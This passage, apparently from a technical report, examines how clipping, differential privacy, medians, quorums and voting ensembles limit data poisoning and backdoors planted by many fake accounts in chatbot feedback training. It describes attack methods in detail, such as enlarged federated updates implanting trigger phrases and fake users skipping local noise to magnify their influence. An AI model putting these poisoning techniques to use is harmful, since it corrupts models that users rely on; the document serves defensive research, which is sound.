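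In theory, a large service can therefore have a strong guarantee against a few hundred accounts, but the model might not learn enough under the noise this requires. Gboard's models have between 2.4 million and 6.4 million parameters, while the open models in the poisoning experiments have billions. The developer adds noise to every parameter, so the total length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the vector would be about 35 times as long as for Gboard's largest model. A developer might avoid much of this increase by training only a small part of the model on feedback.

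### What deployed systems guarantee

Gboard's actual guarantee is much weaker than this calculation suggests, because Google can't choose phones at random and has to use those available at the time. Xu and colleagues therefore use a training method that doesn't need random selection. It limits how often a phone takes part and sets a minimum number of rounds before it can do so again.

The guarantee for deployed models is stated as a number called ρ, which for Gaussian noise is half of μ². More than twenty deployed models had a ρ between 0.2 and 2, or a μ between 0.63 and 2. In the usual notation, their ε ranged from about 4.5 to 16 at a δ of one in ten billion. One account could raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to 4.5% at the strongest setting and to 37% at the weakest. Five accounts could raise it to 80% even at the strongest setting. According to *Private Federated Learning in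 Gboard* (2023), Google deployed its first keyboard model with a formal guarantee in February 2022, for Spanish. Its ρ was 0.81, or a μ of 1.27.

These guarantees are meaningful for one person's privacy but almost meaningless against a group of Sybil accounts. Gboard's populations, estimated at 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones per model, are also smaller than a large chatbot's. When 6,500 phones per round are drawn from a small population, the same phones take part more often, which weakens the guarantee.

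Differential privacy seems to have reduced the quality of these models only slightly, though they do a simple job. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly on more than three language tasks when the number of phones per round rose from 500 to 6,500 and the noise multiplier from 0.54 to 7. Starting from a model pretrained on public web text saved about 1,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues mainly needed more computation and more phones, as McMahan and colleagues had predicted.

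For British English, they estimated the median length of a phone's update and set the clipping limit near it, so that clipping shortened about half of the updates. The model was about as accurate as one trained with a limit that adapted during training. A developer worried about poisoning would prefer a limit near the length of a typical honest update, and such a limit can still produce a usable model.

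The loss of accuracy is easier to see on smaller datasets. Bu and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 handwritten digits with record-level privacy. Their accuracy was 95.0% at a μ of 0.23 and 98.0% at a μ of 4.78. Even the more private model would have a μ of 2.3 against ten poisoned images. A guarantee against hundreds of poisoned examples needs a far larger dataset, whatever the method.

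### Private preference learning

Research on private preference learning is closer to the case of chatbot feedback, but it hasn't yet produced a deployed system with a published user-level guarantee. Zhang and colleagues begin with randomised response, which flips some of the ratings at random. At ε = 1, with one rating per user, this method keeps the true rating 73% of the time. To protect all of a user's ratings together, it has to divide ε by the number of ratings. It then keeps the true rating 52.5% of the time with ten ratings per user, and 50.1% of the time, which is close to chance, with 200.

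Surprisingly, the trained model gets worse when users give more feedback. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error grows with the square root of the number of ratings per user. A per-user cap would help, for the same reason that it reduces noise when a company counts items.

The paper's own method, AUP-RLHF, averages the gradients from each user's ratings and then adds noise to the combined result. It needs less noise because one person's average varies less than any single rating and because the method removes outliers. In tests on summarisation and on generating text with a given sentiment, it did better than the other user-level methods tried, at several model sizes and privacy settings.

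Their theory suggests that privacy adds relatively less error as a service gains users. For a simple reward model, the minimum error for any method has two parts. The statistical error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of users, while the error from privacy shrinks in proportion to the number of users itself. Their method doesn't quite reach this minimum, but its privacy error shrinks at the same rate. By their formulas, with 100 million users and 1,000 features in the reward model, the privacy error would be about a third of the statistical error even at ε = 0.01. This estimate is very rough because the formulas leave out constants that could be large and assume that only the ratings are protected.

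Cho and Sun reach a similar conclusion for methods that make only the reward model private. Privacy adds a separate term to the usual error, and the amount of data and the level of privacy determine which is larger. When they trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, on Anthropic's public preference data, their method did better than existing private methods across the privacy levels they tried. This comparison doesn't show how much quality a company would lose relative to ordinary training.

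### What a weak guarantee does not show

The formula gives an upper bound, not a prediction. If it allows 250 accounts to raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to 83%, the actual probability could be anywhere up to 83%. An ordinary user probably has much less effect than the formula allows.

The proofs have to cover the worst-case attacker, who knows the training method in detail, can submit any data, and uses each extra account to push the model in the direction that helps them most. A chatbot user can only write prompts and rate answers, so they can't steer the model as precisely.

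Group privacy also has to hold for every outcome, including the one that is easiest to change. A group of 250 accounts might change the probability of some outcome as much as the formula allows, but the attacker wants a particular outcome, such as the model recommending insecure code, and that may be much harder to bring about.

The starting probability of 1% is only an example, and a lower one helps the developer. Without poisoning, a model would almost never drop its refusals in response to a random trigger phrase. If the probability of training a model that did so were one in a billion, an attacker in the service with 100 million accounts would need about 458 accounts to raise the guarantee's upper bound to 50%, compared with 178 when the starting probability is 1%. But nobody can measure a probability that small by training models, so a developer would have to assume it.

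The value of ε also doesn't reflect protection from sources other than randomness. A model trained with strict clipping and no noise has no finite ε, yet clipping still limits how much each account can influence it.

Ma and colleagues saw a gap of this kind when they attacked private models. Their attacks worked once they changed enough training examples, but the models were more resistant than the theorem guaranteed. They discussed possible causes and left the explanation to later work.

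## What happened when these limits were tested against poisoning?

Differential privacy limits what an attacker could achieve in the worst case, but real attacks may achieve much less. From 2018 onwards, researchers tested this directly by attacking models they had trained with clipping and noise. Most of these tests predate 2025 and used small image classifiers and small text models, so they are mainly of historical interest. Most also concern federated learning, where attackers have more control than a chatbot user does.

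### Clipping against attackers who write their own updates

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. They wanted it to finish chosen sentences with chosen words, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker trains a copy of the shared model until it has the backdoor, then enlarges the difference between the copy and the original to make up for the server's averaging. If averaging divides each update by 100, an update 100 times as large replaces the shared model with the attacker's copy in a single round.

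This attack was far more powerful than poisoned data alone. With 80,000 participants and no clipping, the attacker needed to control only eight of them to succeed half the time. An attacker who supplied poisoned text but trained on it normally needed 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, but 2,000 (2.5%) according to its results section. A chatbot user is closer to this weaker attacker.

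Clipping prevents an attacker from enlarging his update beyond a set limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested it in rounds of 1,000 participants. The server sends every participant the limit, so the attacker kept his update just inside it. The backdoor still worked if he controlled at least 50 participants (5%) in one round. With a limit of 15 and some added noise, the backdoor worked 25% of the time. Limits and noise strong enough to stop the attack also made the model much less accurate on ordinary text.

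The limit of 15 blocked five of the ten backdoors tested, because those five needed longer updates. The length needed depends on the words involved. In a separate test, a single attacker needed an update of length 53 to make the model write "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". The rarer word "palatable" needed 90, and the much more common "amazing" needed 37. Changing the last word of the trigger from "is" to the rarer "tastes" cut the length for "delicious" to 27. Clipping is therefore weakest against a rare trigger paired with a common response.

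Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that a well-chosen limit can stop an attack without hurting accuracy. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, about 100 images from each, and treated each person as a user. The server picked 30 users per round. The attackers tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s, while honest users could hold correctly labelled copies of the same images.

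With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the attack and had almost no effect on accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so a limit of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the attack, but combining it with a little noise weakened the attack without much loss of accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also found that attacks faded when the attackers made up less than about 1% of users. But they kept the same 3,383 users throughout, so the number of attackers and their share always fell together. One per cent of that group is about 34 people, and the experiment can't show whether the threshold for a service with 100 million users would be 34 accounts or a million.

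They warned that an attacker who planned over several rounds might do better under the same limit. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) presented such an attack, which anticipates other users' contributions. It worked against a tight clipping limit even when the attacker had few chances to take part. The researchers had designed the attack to beat clipping, and server rules that compare users' updates with one another could stop it. They still considered clipping necessary, because it stops a single attacker from sending an extreme update, but not sufficient on its own.

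Every result of this kind warrants caution, because a successful test shows only that a limit stopped the attacks researchers tried, and someone may later design a stronger attack.

### Adding noise on the server

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, compared clipping alone with several ways of adding noise. With central noise, the server clips each user's update and adds noise to the combined result. With local noise, each user's device clips and adds noise during training, before it sends its update.

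They used four tasks, with one attacker in each of 300 rounds:

- In recognising handwritten digits, one white pixel made the model read any digit as 0. There were 2,400 users, 24 per round.
- In classifying photographs, the model labelled red cars as cats. There were 100 users, 10 per round.
- In judging whether tweets were positive or negative, the phrase "I feel great" made the model answer "negative". There were 660,120 users, about 100 per round.
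- In predicting the next word on Reddit, the model completed three sentences about London with the attacker's words. There were 51,548 users, about 10 per round.

Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed by the model's accuracy on its normal task. The Reddit column gives the range across the three sentences.

| Defence | Digits | Photographs | Tweets | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
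| None | 88%, 92% | 90%, 84% | 95%, 80% | 78–83%, about 20% |
| Clipping only | 37%, 90% | 26%, unchanged | 43%, unchanged | 60–70%, 20% |
| Clipping and weak noise | 16%, little change | 14%, little change | 35%, not given | 55–60%, 17% |
| Local noise (ε from 1.7 to 3) | 10%, 62% or 69% | 10%, 67% | 20%, 58% | 43–55%, 15% |
| Central noise (ε from 1.2 to 3) | 6%, 78% | 8%, 78% | 15%, 55% | 39–50%, 16% |

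The clipping limits in the second and third rows were 5 for digits, 10 for photographs and Reddit, and 15 for tweets. The weak noise is too small to give a useful privacy guarantee. The paper gives two different accuracy figures for local noise on digits.

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy protects better than clipping alone or clipping with weak noise. Their table supports this, but the result depends partly on the clipping limits they chose. When they lowered the limit for digits from 5 to 3, clipping alone cut the attack's success to 7% and left accuracy at about 90%. Central noise did only slightly better, at 6%, and accuracy fell to 78%. In this test, a suitable clipping limit provided nearly all the protection with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

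With less noise, the private models did no better than clipping alone. The attack on digits succeeded 38% of the time at an ε of 8, and the attack on photographs succeeded 48% of the time at an ε of 6, compared with 26% for clipping alone. The private runs may have used different clipping limits, which would make the comparison less direct.

The accuracy losses are serious. The tweet model chose between two answers, so an accuracy of 55% is little better than guessing, and the model may resist the attack simply because it has learned so little. On Reddit, the fall from 20% to 16% means that the model lost about a fifth of its correct predictions. The attack still worked there 39% to 50% of the time under central noise.

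These losses probably overstate what a large company would face. The digit test had only 24 users per round, while McMahan and colleagues estimated that a private model needs thousands.

The attack on digits also achieved much less than the privacy guarantee allowed. An ε of 3 allows one user to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 20, enough to raise it from 5% to 100%, but the attack succeeded 6% of the time. A stronger attack might have come closer to the limit, so the gap doesn't show how much safety a developer can count on.

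### More attackers

Protection weakened as the number of attackers grew. Naseri and colleagues repeated the digit and photograph tests with 100 users, all of whom took part in every round. With 10 attackers among them, central noise cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 20% on digits and from 58% to 30% on photographs. Accuracy on digits dropped from 98% to 82%.

With 50 attackers, clipping alone cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 47% on digits and from 85% to 68% on photographs. It also reduced accuracy from 96% to 91% on digits and from 86% to 78% on photographs. The same clipping limits had barely reduced accuracy when there was one attacker per round.

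On Reddit, attackers who made up 5% of users (about 2,600 accounts) succeeded 76–82% of the time without a defence. Clipping reduced their success rate to 56–63%. When attackers made up 10% of users, central noise reduced the rate from 78–87% to 42–50%.

Group privacy would guarantee nothing in any of these cases, but there was still partial protection in practice, and it declined gradually as the number of attackers grew. A developer may therefore get some benefit against a few hundred accounts from a setting whose formal guarantee covers only one or two.

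### Real attacks compared with the certificate

Xie and colleagues proved that a private model's answers can't change if there are few enough attackers. They also attacked their own models to see how close real attacks come to the proven limit. They trained digit and photograph classifiers on data divided among 200 users, and a tweet classifier on data from 805 users. The server picked 20 users per round for digits, 40 for photographs and 10 for tweets, with clipping limits of 0.7, 1 and 0.5 respectively.

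The attackers tried relabelling images, adding a trigger, and splitting a trigger into pieces that different attackers taught the model separately. They also multiplied their updates by 50 or 100. None of these choices made much difference, because the server clipped every update to the limit and then added noise. This is good evidence that clipping on the server removes the advantage of very large updates, which made the 2018 attack so powerful.

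When there were few attackers, the strongest attacks came close to the proven limit. With more attackers, they fell short of it. Xie and colleagues say this could be because stronger attacks remain undiscovered or because a tighter limit can be proved.

The paper also compares protecting whole users with protecting single images. At an ε of about 0.4 on digits, the certificate for whole users covered about five attackers, who the paper estimates could hold roughly 1,250 poisoned images between them. The certificate for single images covered about 12 poisoned images. The comparison is approximate because one experiment had 200 users and the other had 10, but it suggests that a user-level limit can protect against many more poisoned samples when an attacker concentrates them in a few accounts.

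When the researchers gave users less similar data, the model became less accurate, its confidence in the right answer fell, and the certificate covered fewer attackers. Chatbot users ask about very different things, which would probably weaken a certificate for feedback training too.

### Clipping each training example

A company that trains on its own servers could clip the gradient of each training example more easily than a whole account's update, since most tools for private training already clip each example. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this clipping, with added noise, on classifiers for shopping records, pictures of clothing and photographs.

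The researchers began by measuring how poisoned examples differ from clean ones during training. They added 100 poisoned pictures, each a dress with a faint image of a coat laid over it, to 10,800 clean pictures of dresses and coats. The gradients of the poisoned pictures were longer than those of the clean ones and pointed in a different direction. The difference in length was larger when the researchers added the same poisoned pictures to the training of a model that had already learned the task, because such a model already fit the clean pictures well and their gradients were short.

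Training on feedback resembles this second case, because the model already answers most prompts well. A clipping limit near the length of an ordinary gradient would then shorten mainly the gradients from poisoned ratings that contradict the model. This is an inference from image classifiers, because Hong and colleagues did not test ratings. An attacker who can only reward answers that the model already gives may also produce shorter gradients than one who writes his own examples.

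Clipping and noise helped against most of the attacks they tried:

- When the attacker gave random wrong labels to some of the training data to make the model worse in general, the damage fell by half.
- When the attacker used one poisoned example to make the model misclassify one particular input, the attack failed.
- When the attacker used many poisoned examples for the same purpose, he needed more of them.
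- Against one very strong attack on general accuracy, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic, the defence did little.

These benefits appeared even when the noise was too weak to give any meaningful privacy. Hong and colleagues suggest that the defence was weak against the strong attack because clipping shortens a poisoned gradient without changing its direction. Noise doesn't reliably correct the direction either.

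Clipping each example's gradient does not limit an account's total influence, because someone who submits 250 poisoned examples can contribute up to the clipping limit 250 times. But clipping can make a per-user cap more effective by raising the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs. If it raised that number from 250 to 500, an attacker facing a cap of 10 examples per account would need 50 accounts instead of 25. With a cap of c examples per account and a limit of S on each gradient, one account can contribute at most c × S in a single pass through the data. This gives the company a crude per-account limit without computing a separate update for each account.

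### When users add the noise themselves

Local noise appeals to people who don't trust the server, because the server never receives their exact data. It reduces accuracy more than central noise does for the same protection. To hide one user's whole update, a server adds noise once per round. If 1,000 devices each add that much noise instead, the combined noise is about 32 times as large, the square root of 1,000. Naseri and colleagues avoided some of this loss by using local noise to hide single records instead of whole users, so their local and central ε values do not describe the same protection.

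Local noise has a worse problem when some users are malicious, because attackers control their own devices and can skip the noise. Naseri and colleagues found that when only honest users added noise, the attack was more successful than with no defence. With 30 attackers among 100 users, honest users' accuracy also fell from about 96% to 76% on digits and from about 90% to 73% on photographs. A likely explanation is that clipping and noise weakened honest users' contributions to the model, while the attackers' contributions stayed at full strength.

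This effect is easier to see in simple statistics than in neural networks. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, studied systems that use noisy reports to estimate how common something is. Google has used such a system to learn which home pages Chrome users choose, and Apple has used one to find popular emojis.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of users liked an answer, and each user's device sometimes flips the rating before sending it. Let p be the chance that a device reports a real thumbs-up as a thumbs-up, and q the chance that it reports a real thumbs-down as a thumbs-up. The company corrects for the flipping with this formula:

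estimated share = (reported share − q) / (p − q)

At an ε of 0.1, p is 0.525 and q is 0.475. If 10,000 honest users all dislike the answer, about 4,750 devices report a thumbs-up anyway, and the formula gives an estimate of zero. If an attacker then adds 100 fake accounts that skip the flipping step and always report a thumbs-up, the reported share rises only from 47.5% to about 48.0%. But the formula divides that increase by 0.05, so the estimated share rises to about 10%. If the fake accounts had gone through the flipping step, the estimate would have been about 1%.

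Each fake report therefore counts as (1 − q) / (p − q) people, which for two options equals:

e^ε / (e^ε − 1)

With local noise, an attacker has the influence of about 1.6 people at an ε of 1, 10.5 at 0.1 and 100 at 0.01. Stronger privacy (a lower ε) increases the attacker's influence because the company has to magnify the reports to recover the faint honest signal, which magnifies the fake ones by the same factor. When the noise is added on the server, stronger privacy reduces the attacker's influence.

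Cao and colleagues confirmed this trade-off between privacy and security in theory and in experiments. On each of three datasets, an attacker whose fake users made up 5% of the total could push ten randomly chosen items into the list of the 15 most popular. In one test, the attack raised the combined estimated share of ten items by 158 percentage points, although true shares cannot total more than 100% when each user holds one item. Rescaling the estimates to add up to 100% cut the gain to 46 points, and detecting the fake users cut it almost to zero. But with a different reporting method, both defences together still left a gain of 43 points.

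Detection has since improved. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, presented a method for detecting fake users that scored about 0.8 in most tests of the standard attack, compared with about 0.3 for the earlier method. A score of 1 means finding every fake user without accusing any honest one. They also designed a stealthier attack, in which fake reports imitate the statistical pattern of honest ones. They tried only to detect that this attack was happening, and succeeded in almost every setting tested.

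Their work also suggests a partial remedy: taking the random choices away from users. In some of these systems, either the user or the server can choose the random rule that scrambles an answer. When the server chooses, an attacker has much less freedom to craft a powerful report. If he has to follow the whole procedure and can lie only about his answer, his reports look exactly like an honest user's, but each has only an honest user's influence.

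The same weakness would affect a company that asked phones or browsers to flip some ratings before sending them, as in the randomised response that Zhang and colleagues studied. If each of a user's ten ratings had an ε of 0.1 and the company corrected for the flipping in the usual way, an attacker who skipped the flipping would give each rating about ten times the weight of an honest one. The company can avoid this by collecting unaltered ratings and adding noise on its own servers, but its users then have to trust it.

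A more recent result depends on the same weakness, although it looks alarming. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a backdoor attack on differentially private federated learning. Across four image and text datasets, it succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences designed to find and remove malicious updates. In the main tests, 30 of 120 users took part in each round, and 20% of these were malicious.

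The attack assumes that users add their own noise, so malicious users can choose theirs. This is not the case when a company clips each account's update and adds the noise itself, so the 90.3% is not evidence against limits that the server enforces. The noise in these tests also protected single records rather than whole users. According to the paper's abstract, the countermeasures the researchers tried made the model considerably less useful.

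When malicious users added noise as instructed, their attacks were weaker, but the filters could no longer distinguish their updates from honest ones. A company that adds noise centrally should therefore do any search for suspicious accounts before adding the noise. If the search uses other users' data to decide whom to exclude, the company must include the search in its privacy calculation, because one person's data could affect whether someone else is excluded.

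### How far these results apply to chatbot ratings

The attackers in most of the federated tests could choose every parameter of their update and knew the exact limit, so the results probably understate how well clipping would work on ratings.

The attacker in the digit test could also move the model a long way. He took part in all 300 rounds, with 24 users per round and a limit of 5, so clipping allowed him to move the model by up to 300 × 5 / 24, or about 63, over the course of training. Even so, he succeeded only 37% of the time. At a limit of 3, he could move the model by up to about 38 and succeeded 7% of the time. If a company made one pass over its accounts with 1,000 accounts per round and a limit of 5, 250 poisoned accounts could move the model by at most 250 × 5 / 1,000, or about 1.3, which is a fiftieth of what the attacker in the digit test could do at the same limit.

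That comparison is encouraging but can't be taken literally, because the same distance has different effects in different models. A movement of 1.3 may be trivial in a small digit classifier but enough to plant a behaviour in a language model with billions of parameters, where many small changes can add up. The largest text model in these tests, Naseri and colleagues' word predictor, had 10 million parameters.

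It is even harder to predict from these tests how much accuracy a large service would lose by adding noise, because it would have both more users in each round and far more parameters. The results for clipping without noise are easier to apply to a large service, because clipping reduced accuracy very little in several tests when the limit was a little above the length of a typical honest update.

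The tests provide the least evidence about attacks that use a small, fixed number of poisoned samples. Sun and colleagues changed the share of attackers within the same group of users, and Naseri and colleagues changed datasets, round sizes and clipping limits together when they moved between tasks. None of these training experiments held the number of poisoned accounts fixed while adding honest ones. None used preference learning, so they do not show whether a limit on each account would stop 250 poisoned ratings.

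A direct test would take a dataset that records which account gave each rating and add poisoned ratings from 25 accounts, then 250. Researchers would train the same language model with no limit, with a cap, and with per-account clipping, and repeat every run with 10,000, 100,000 and a million honest accounts. They would also have to use both small and large numbers of accounts per round, since this determines how far each poisoned account can move the model.

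## Can feedback be combined so that an attacker needs more accounts as the user base grows?

With caps and clipping, the company limits what each account contributes and then adds the contributions together. An attacker may therefore need no more accounts as the service grows, unless the company also uses larger training rounds or a lot of noise. Other rules compare the number of accounts that support a change with the number that don't. Honest users then count against the attacker, who may need more accounts as the number of honest users grows.

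### Medians and trimmed means

The simplest such rule replaces the average rating with the median, the middle value when the ratings are in order. Suppose ten honest people score an answer out of 10 and give it 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and three attackers each give it 10. The attackers raise the average from 3.5 to 5, but they raise the median only from 3.5 to 4. A trimmed mean discards a few ratings at each end and averages the rest. If it discards three at each end here, the result is also 4.

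| Rule | Honest raters only | With three attackers scoring 10 | With three attackers scoring 100, if the scale allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5 | 5.0 | 25.8 |
| Median | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |

The median depends on how many ratings lie on each side of it, so extreme scores have no extra effect. It can't rise above 5, the highest honest score, until there are as many attackers as honest raters. If 1,000 honest people had rated the answer, the attacker would need 1,000 accounts. A trimmed mean gives similar protection if it discards at least as many ratings at each end as there are attackers.

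The median also loses information. When people can give only a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, it becomes a majority vote, so an answer that 51% of people like gets the same result as one that 99% like.

A developer can also take medians of reward weights instead of ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an algorithm that estimates a separate set of weights for each labeller, then takes the median of each weight across labellers. This is meant to ensure that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. The guarantee is only approximate, partly because the algorithm estimates each person's weights from limited data. Estimating them would be difficult for a chatbot, since many users give only one or two ratings.

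Another option is to take the median of each parameter's change across all the accounts in a training round. But if only one account in 50 rates answers about a particular medicine, the median will be close to what it would have been without those ratings, so the model will learn little from them, whether they are honest or poisoned. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also cites studies in which malicious participants substantially reduced the accuracy of models trained with medians and similar rules.

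### Prompts that only the attacker rates

A chatbot writes a new answer to almost every prompt, so two people seldom rate the same one. Taking the median rating therefore gives little protection, because the median of a single rating is that rating. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness in any system where people vote on a huge number of items, such as social media posts. If no honest voter has scored an item, a single malicious voter can give it any score.

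Their remedy is to limit how far one voter can move any item's score. They do this with a regularised median, which is the value of z that minimises:

z² / (2L) + |z − r₁| + |z − r₂| + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the ratings, and L is a limit that the developer chooses. The first term pulls the score towards zero with strength z/L, which grows as the score moves away from zero. Each rating pulls the score towards itself with a strength of 1, however far away it is. One rating can therefore hold the score at most L from zero, and F ratings can hold it at most F × L from zero.

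With L = 0.1, three attackers who score an unrated item 10 raise it to only 0.3, whereas an ordinary median would give 10. The same limit applies to the ten honest raters from the earlier example, who on their own would raise the score to only 1.0, well short of the 3.5 they meant. A hundred honest raters with the same pattern of scores would give 3, and three attackers could not change that score.

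This rule limits the damage, but the number of accounts an attacker needs still doesn't grow with the service. Raising an unrated item to a score of 5 takes 50 accounts at L = 0.1, whether the service has a thousand users or a billion. The company could lower L as it gains users, but honest people would then also need more ratings to make a difference. Allouah and colleagues prove that their full method recovers an opinion that everyone shares once each item has more than this number of voters:

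(8 / L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

For items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the gaps are 4 and 1, so the formula gives 1,280 voters per item at L = 0.1 and 12,800 at L = 0.01. These numbers are enough to guarantee success, but fewer voters might be enough in practice.

The full method, called Mehestan, also corrects for harsh and generous raters. It rescales each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1, adjusts them by comparing voters who scored the same items, then takes the regularised median for each item. A limit applies at every stage where voters influence one another. In tests on synthetic data with 150 voters and 300 items, a limit of L = 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and improved it when some voters were malicious. At the lowest voting rates, Mehestan did worse than a simpler median, because too few voters had scored the same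 items for it to compare them.

Chatbot feedback is far sparser than this, because different users usually rate none of the same items. The company would first have to group similar prompts and answers and treat each group as one item.

### Quorums

Once the company has such groups, it can require a quorum, using a pattern of feedback such as "people prefer answers that recommend this library" only if at least t separate accounts support it. If t is fixed at 100, an attacker needs 100 accounts regardless of the service's size. If t is one for every 100,000 accounts, the attacker needs 10 accounts on a service with a million users and 10,000 on one with a billion. The company ignores any pattern with fewer than t supporting accounts, however many ratings each account submits.

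Privacy researchers developed a similar rule, called partition selection, for publishing lists of things that people have typed. *DP-SIPS* (2023) gives search queries and vocabulary extraction as examples. A query that only one person typed might contain that person's name and illness, so merely listing it could reveal private information. According to *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026), some of the earliest work, in 2009, dealt with search logs. It added random noise to each query's count and published only the queries whose noisy count exceeded a threshold.

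Later systems follow much the same procedure. *Plume* (2022) describes one that counts the distinct users behind each item and assumes a maximum number of items per user. A quorum for feedback would need that limit too, or an attacker could use the same accounts to get any number of patterns accepted.

A threshold high enough for privacy is still much too low to stop poisoning. If each user supports one item and the noise follows the usual Laplace distribution, the threshold only has to keep an item with a single supporter from appearing with a probability above δ. That requires:

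threshold = 1 + ln(1 / 2δ) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 1/(10n), where n is the number of users, the threshold is about 16 for a million users and 23 for a billion. An attacker with 250 accounts would easily exceed it in either case.

Privacy research also has a goal that conflicts with a defender's. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) defines the goal as releasing as many items as possible while protecting each user, so a better algorithm lets more rare items through. A developer worried about poisoning would have to separately set a higher minimum number of users per item. *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) applies such a minimum to data that keeps arriving, handling an item only once a set number of users have contributed to it.

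### Who falls below the quorum

A high quorum excludes feedback from honest people with unusual needs. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts and a quorum of 1,000. If 20,000 of its users write in a minority language and 2% of them rate answers, the company gets feedback in that language from 400 accounts. None of it would count, even if all 400 agreed. If the service then doubled by gaining English speakers, the quorum would rise to 2,000 and these users would be even further from reaching it.

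The company could set a separate quorum for each language, such as 1% of the accounts that give feedback in it. In this example the quorum would be four accounts, so an attacker could meet it with four accounts that write in that language. A small group of Sybil accounts could meet any quorum low enough for a small community to meet. There seems to be no published measurement of how much quality minority-language users would lose. The loss would depend on how well the model learns their language from other data.

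People with rare illnesses, programmers who use obscure software, and a pharmacist who is the only one to notice that an answer gives the wrong dose would have the same problem. Their corrections can be more useful than another thousand ratings on a popular subject. A company could send patterns that miss the quorum to human reviewers instead of discarding them, but reviewers can check only a small part of the feedback on a large service.

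### When do two ratings show the same pattern?

Counting how many users support a pattern is harder for ratings than for search queries, where two people who type identical text have made the same query. One person may upvote an answer that explains how to repair a dripping tap, and another an answer about a leaking faucet. If the matching is too strict, these count as two patterns with one supporter each, and the company discards both. An attacker can avoid this by using the same wording across all his accounts, so strict matching makes a quorum harder for honest users to reach than for him.

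If the matching is too loose, poisoned ratings can be counted as part of a popular pattern. An attacker might upvote short pieces of code that contain a security flaw, and the company might record only that users like short code. Backdoors are especially hard to catch. If the company groups ratings by subject and the attacker uses his trigger on popular subjects, honest users help those groups reach the quorum, and the trigger goes unnoticed.

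The company could apply a quorum to the text itself and remove any phrase that fewer than t accounts have typed. This would probably remove a trigger made of random characters, but it would also remove rare names and technical terms. It wouldn't stop a trigger that occurs naturally, such as the company name that Hu and colleagues used in a file path.

Software can match meaning instead of exact wording, but the published evidence covers only simple cases. In *Defense via Consensus* (2026), Narang, Tajdini and colleagues trained two models to end every answer with a joke, which one introduced with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". When a combined model could write only what both models supported word by word, 5 of its 128 answers ended with a labelled joke. When the researchers also counted similar short continuations as agreement, 111 did. Real feedback differs in far more than one label,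 and the researchers say that richer cases need more care in choosing what counts as similar.

### Separate models that vote

A company can avoid matching individual ratings by training several models on different users' feedback and letting them vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed the method for image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. A hash function, which turns each training example into a number that looks random, assigns every example to one of k groups.
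2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. All k models classify each new input.
4. The class with the most votes is the final answer.

Each poisoned example affects one group and can therefore change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The certificate is therefore half the lead, rounded down:

poisoned examples tolerated = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2

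When votes are tied, a fixed rule picks the winner, which can reduce the certificate by one.

In this form the certificate counts examples, so someone with one account and 250 ratings could affect up to 250 groups. The federated version, FLCert, assigns users to groups by hashing their IDs, so each account affects one group however much it submits. An earlier paper, *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), used random groups that could overlap. In one FLCert test on handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues divided 1,000 participants into 500 groups. Even with 100 malicious participants, the certificate guaranteed the right answer on 81% of test digits, whatever the attackers did.

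An answer can be certified against 250 accounts only if it leads the runner-up by about 500 votes, so the company needs more than 500 models even if they almost all agree. If 80% of the models choose one answer and 20% another, it needs about 830. If the top two answers get 60% and 30%, it needs about 1,670.

The vote also protects against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison. It also helps with prompts that only the attacker rates. A median counts only the people who rated an item, but here every group votes. Groups of honest users with no feedback on the subject usually vote against the attacker, because they give the answer the model would have given before training.

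This works best when the original model is confident. On an obscure subject, 500 models might give 150 votes to the true answer, 120 to a false one and the rest to other answers. The lead is then 30, so the certificate covers 15 accounts.

### How the number of accounts grows

The certificate can cover more poisoned accounts as a service grows, because the company can create more groups without making them smaller. If each model needs feedback from 10,000 accounts, a service with a million accounts can train 100 models and tolerate at most 50 poisoned accounts. With 10 million accounts the limit is 500, and with 100 million it is 5,000. The number of accounts an attacker needs grows in proportion to the user base, but so does the number of models the company has to run for every answer.

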